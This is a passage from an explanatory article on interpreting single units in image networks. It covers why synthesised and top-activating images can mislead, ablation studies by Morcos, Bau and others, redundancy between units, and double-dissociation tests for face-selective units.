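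The paper's proof uses a similar pair of functions made of straight lines. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs until halfway and then stays at its maximum. At the halfway point they differ by the whole range, so any single prediction there must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. Someone who always guesses the middle of the range, without looking at the images, is never wrong by more than half the range, so in the worst case the images don't improve on this guess.

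Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the person knows about the unit | Can they predict the activation within a small error? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a neural network | No | No |
| Brightening a pixel always pushes the activation the same way, or leaves it unchanged | No | No |
| The activation changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
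| It is a weighted sum of several pixels plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one pixel plus a constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that a correct prediction isn't guaranteed, though a person may still happen to predict some units well. The second-last row differs from the earlier linear example, which recovered its weights perfectly, because the limit on the image is different. If each pixel can vary freely between 0 and 1, the best image sets pixels with positive weights to 1 and those with negative weights to 0, so it doesn't show how large the weights are. In the linear example, the limit was on the length of the whole image, so multiplying the best image, (0.6, 0.8, 0), by its activation of 5 gives back the weights (3, 4, 0). Geirhos and colleagues mention that regularisation could help in this way for linear functions, but a unit deep inside a network is not linear.

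The theorem concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how often training produces units that would mislead, so it is unclear how much this should worry someone looking at a face neuron. The functions in the proof are simple enough for a network to learn easily, but ordinary training on photographs might favour units that are easier to predict. The paper leaves this as an open problem. In experiments, people predict units better than chance, which is consistent with the theorem.

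The argument also applies to top-activating photographs, since two units can share the same top ten and respond very differently to the rest. Measuring responses to images that activate the units less strongly helps. For example, a few activations for half-covered faces would distinguish unit A from unit B.

Geirhos and colleagues consider synthesised images very useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and hope for networks whose structure makes the images more reliable. They also looked for a link between simplicity and ease of interpretation in 84 units that people had already been tested on. For each unit, they started a search from each of 20 top photographs and measured how sharply the gradient turned at each step. Units with straighter paths at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score). A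 second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, showed no such link, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

### Switching units off

Even a complete account of what activates a unit would leave out how its activation affects the rest of the network. Both kinds of picture depend only on the part of the network that leads up to the unit. If someone replaced all the later weights with random numbers, the top-activating photographs and the synthesised image would stay the same, though the network's answers would be useless.

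Researchers usually test what a unit contributes by ablating it. They fix its activation at some value, usually zero, without changing any weights, and measure how much worse the network performs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to test whether selective units matter more than others. They cite the 2012 face neuron paper among the work that had drawn attention to such units.

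They tested a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each unit, or each whole channel in the convolutional networks, they computed a selectivity index with the same formula as in the monkey study, comparing average activation for the class that activated it most with that for all the other classes. They then removed the unit or channel and measured how much the network's error on new images rose.

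In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it was 0.095, and removing many highly selective units had very little effect. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others. A measure that also counts a unit's partial information about many classes led to similar conclusions.

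The damage from fixing a unit's activation depends partly on the value chosen. Morcos and colleagues found, to their surprise, that fixing a unit at its average activation harmed the network more than fixing it at zero. This may be because many units are at zero for most images, so a constant average value adds a signal where the later layers normally receive none.

How much removing units harms a network also depends on how the network was trained. Networks that had to memorise shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as the team removed more units. Among 200 networks with the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images tolerated removals better than the five that did worst. A face neuron that one network can do without might therefore be important in another.

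### Damage to one class

Removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on one class while barely changing overall accuracy. In a test with 1,000 classes of equal size, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points if the other classes were unaffected. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured the loss for each class separately and recorded the largest loss caused by removing each unit. The results suggest that individual units carry information specialised to a subset of classes.

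In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed channels from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The layer has 512 channels. For each kind of scene, they ranked the channels by how much removing each one harmed the network's performance on the training photographs, then measured the effect of removing groups of channels on new photographs.

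The four most important channels for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. In the table, accuracy for ski resorts is the score on a balanced test of telling them from all other scenes, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Channels removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
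| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four channels eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing, and removing twenty eliminated almost all of it. Yet accuracy over all scenes fell by only 0.7 points. When the twenty most important channels for each of the 365 scenes were removed in turn, accuracy on that scene averaged 53.0 per cent. An overall measure like the one Morcos and colleagues used could easily miss such effects, although the two studies also differ in their networks and in how they chose the units.

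The team chose these channels for the damage their removal caused and looked at their labels afterwards. The result therefore shows that channels the network needs can have sensible labels, not that every channel with a clear label is needed. The wider claim has some support, because channels that ranked among the top four for many scenes also tended to match a labelled concept more closely. Several channels in the layer matched "head", but the ski resort test did not examine their role.

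In a network that generates images, the effect of removing a unit is directly visible. Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a network that draws churches, and more than half of the tree area disappeared from its pictures. The network filled the gaps with the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors only in plausible places, such as where a window had been, and not in the sky. These units help to draw objects rather than respond to them, so the experiment can't be repeated in quite this form on a face neuron in a classifier. It does show that a unit's effect can depend on the rest of the network's activity.

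### Why a small effect can mislead

Suppose two units each have an activation of 2 for a face and 0 otherwise, and a later unit activates whenever their sum is above 1. When the image is a face, switching off either of the two leaves a sum of 2, so the later unit still activates. Switching off both reduces the sum to 0, and it doesn't. Testing the two units one at a time would suggest that neither matters, though the network can't detect a face without at least one of them.

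*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes a small network for handwritten digits that misclassified most images of one digit class when the researchers removed two particular units together, but not when they removed either one alone.

Some training methods encourage such copies, including dropout, which switches off random units during training. Morcos and colleagues explain that storing the same information in several places protects a network against this, but that dropout doesn't encourage more copies than its rate requires. Several channels in Bau's scene network match "head", so removing only one would be a weak test of whether the network uses heads.

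Removing groups of channels is a better test, but there are too many groups to try them all. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three. Researchers can rank the channels by their individual effects, as Bau and colleagues did, but this could miss a pair in which either channel fully compensates for the loss of the other. Grouping channels by the similarity of their activations would be more likely to find such a pair.

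Redundancy may also explain some of the conflicting results on selectivity. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that a later study confirmed the original findings for single units, but that when the study removed units cumulatively, its results suggested selectivity is beneficial.

### Training networks to avoid selective units

Ablation can test whether a finished network relies on a unit, but not whether the network had to learn such a unit. To study this, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training goal that discourages or encourages class selectivity. If networks trained to avoid selective units performed much worse, that would suggest selectivity is necessary.

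They found that networks don't need to learn class-selective units, and that learning them can sometimes impair performance. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they warn that studying class selectivity in single neurons may mislead researchers who want to understand the network as a whole. This doesn't contradict the ski resort result, because a network may depend heavily on its class-selective units even if a different network could do the same job without them.

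*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. A selective unit could therefore help a network to learn but matter little by the end, in which case ablation of the finished network would miss its contribution. The paper also summarises follow-up work by Leavitt and Morcos, in which encouraging selectivity made networks more resistant to adversarial examples and reducing it made them more resistant to natural disturbances of the image. Ablation tests should therefore measure accuracy on altered photographs as well as clean ones.

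### Testing whether a network uses face units

All these experiments concern selectivity for the classes a network was trained to name. Morcos and colleagues state that they did not study selectivity for features. If a face neuron in an ImageNet network helps it to recognise other things, as Yosinski and colleagues suggested, the per-class losses from removing it could show this. They should be largest for classes such as objects that people often wear or hold.

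*A tale of two lexica* describes work by Dobs and colleagues, who trained two networks with the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other to categorise objects. Each network did worse than the other on the task it had not been trained for. This suggests that the most useful features for faces differ from those for objects, but comparing whole networks doesn't identify which units either one uses.

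A researcher can test units by taking one network trained to recognise both faces and objects, removing the filters that matter most for faces, and measuring how much performance drops on each task. The researcher then does the same with the filters that matter most for objects. If each removal causes a large loss on its own task and a small loss on the other, the result is what neuroscientists call a double dissociation. This is better evidence that the filters are specialised than a loss for faces alone, which could occur simply because recognising faces is harder and suffers first from any damage.

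*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) cites research showing that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations based on them, can give insufficient or biased evidence of causation. In an artificial network, though, a researcher can undo each removal and try another. Removing many random groups of units, each the same size as the group of face units, would show how much damage to expect from losing that many units. Removing the face units in different combinations could show whether they compensate for one another's loss.
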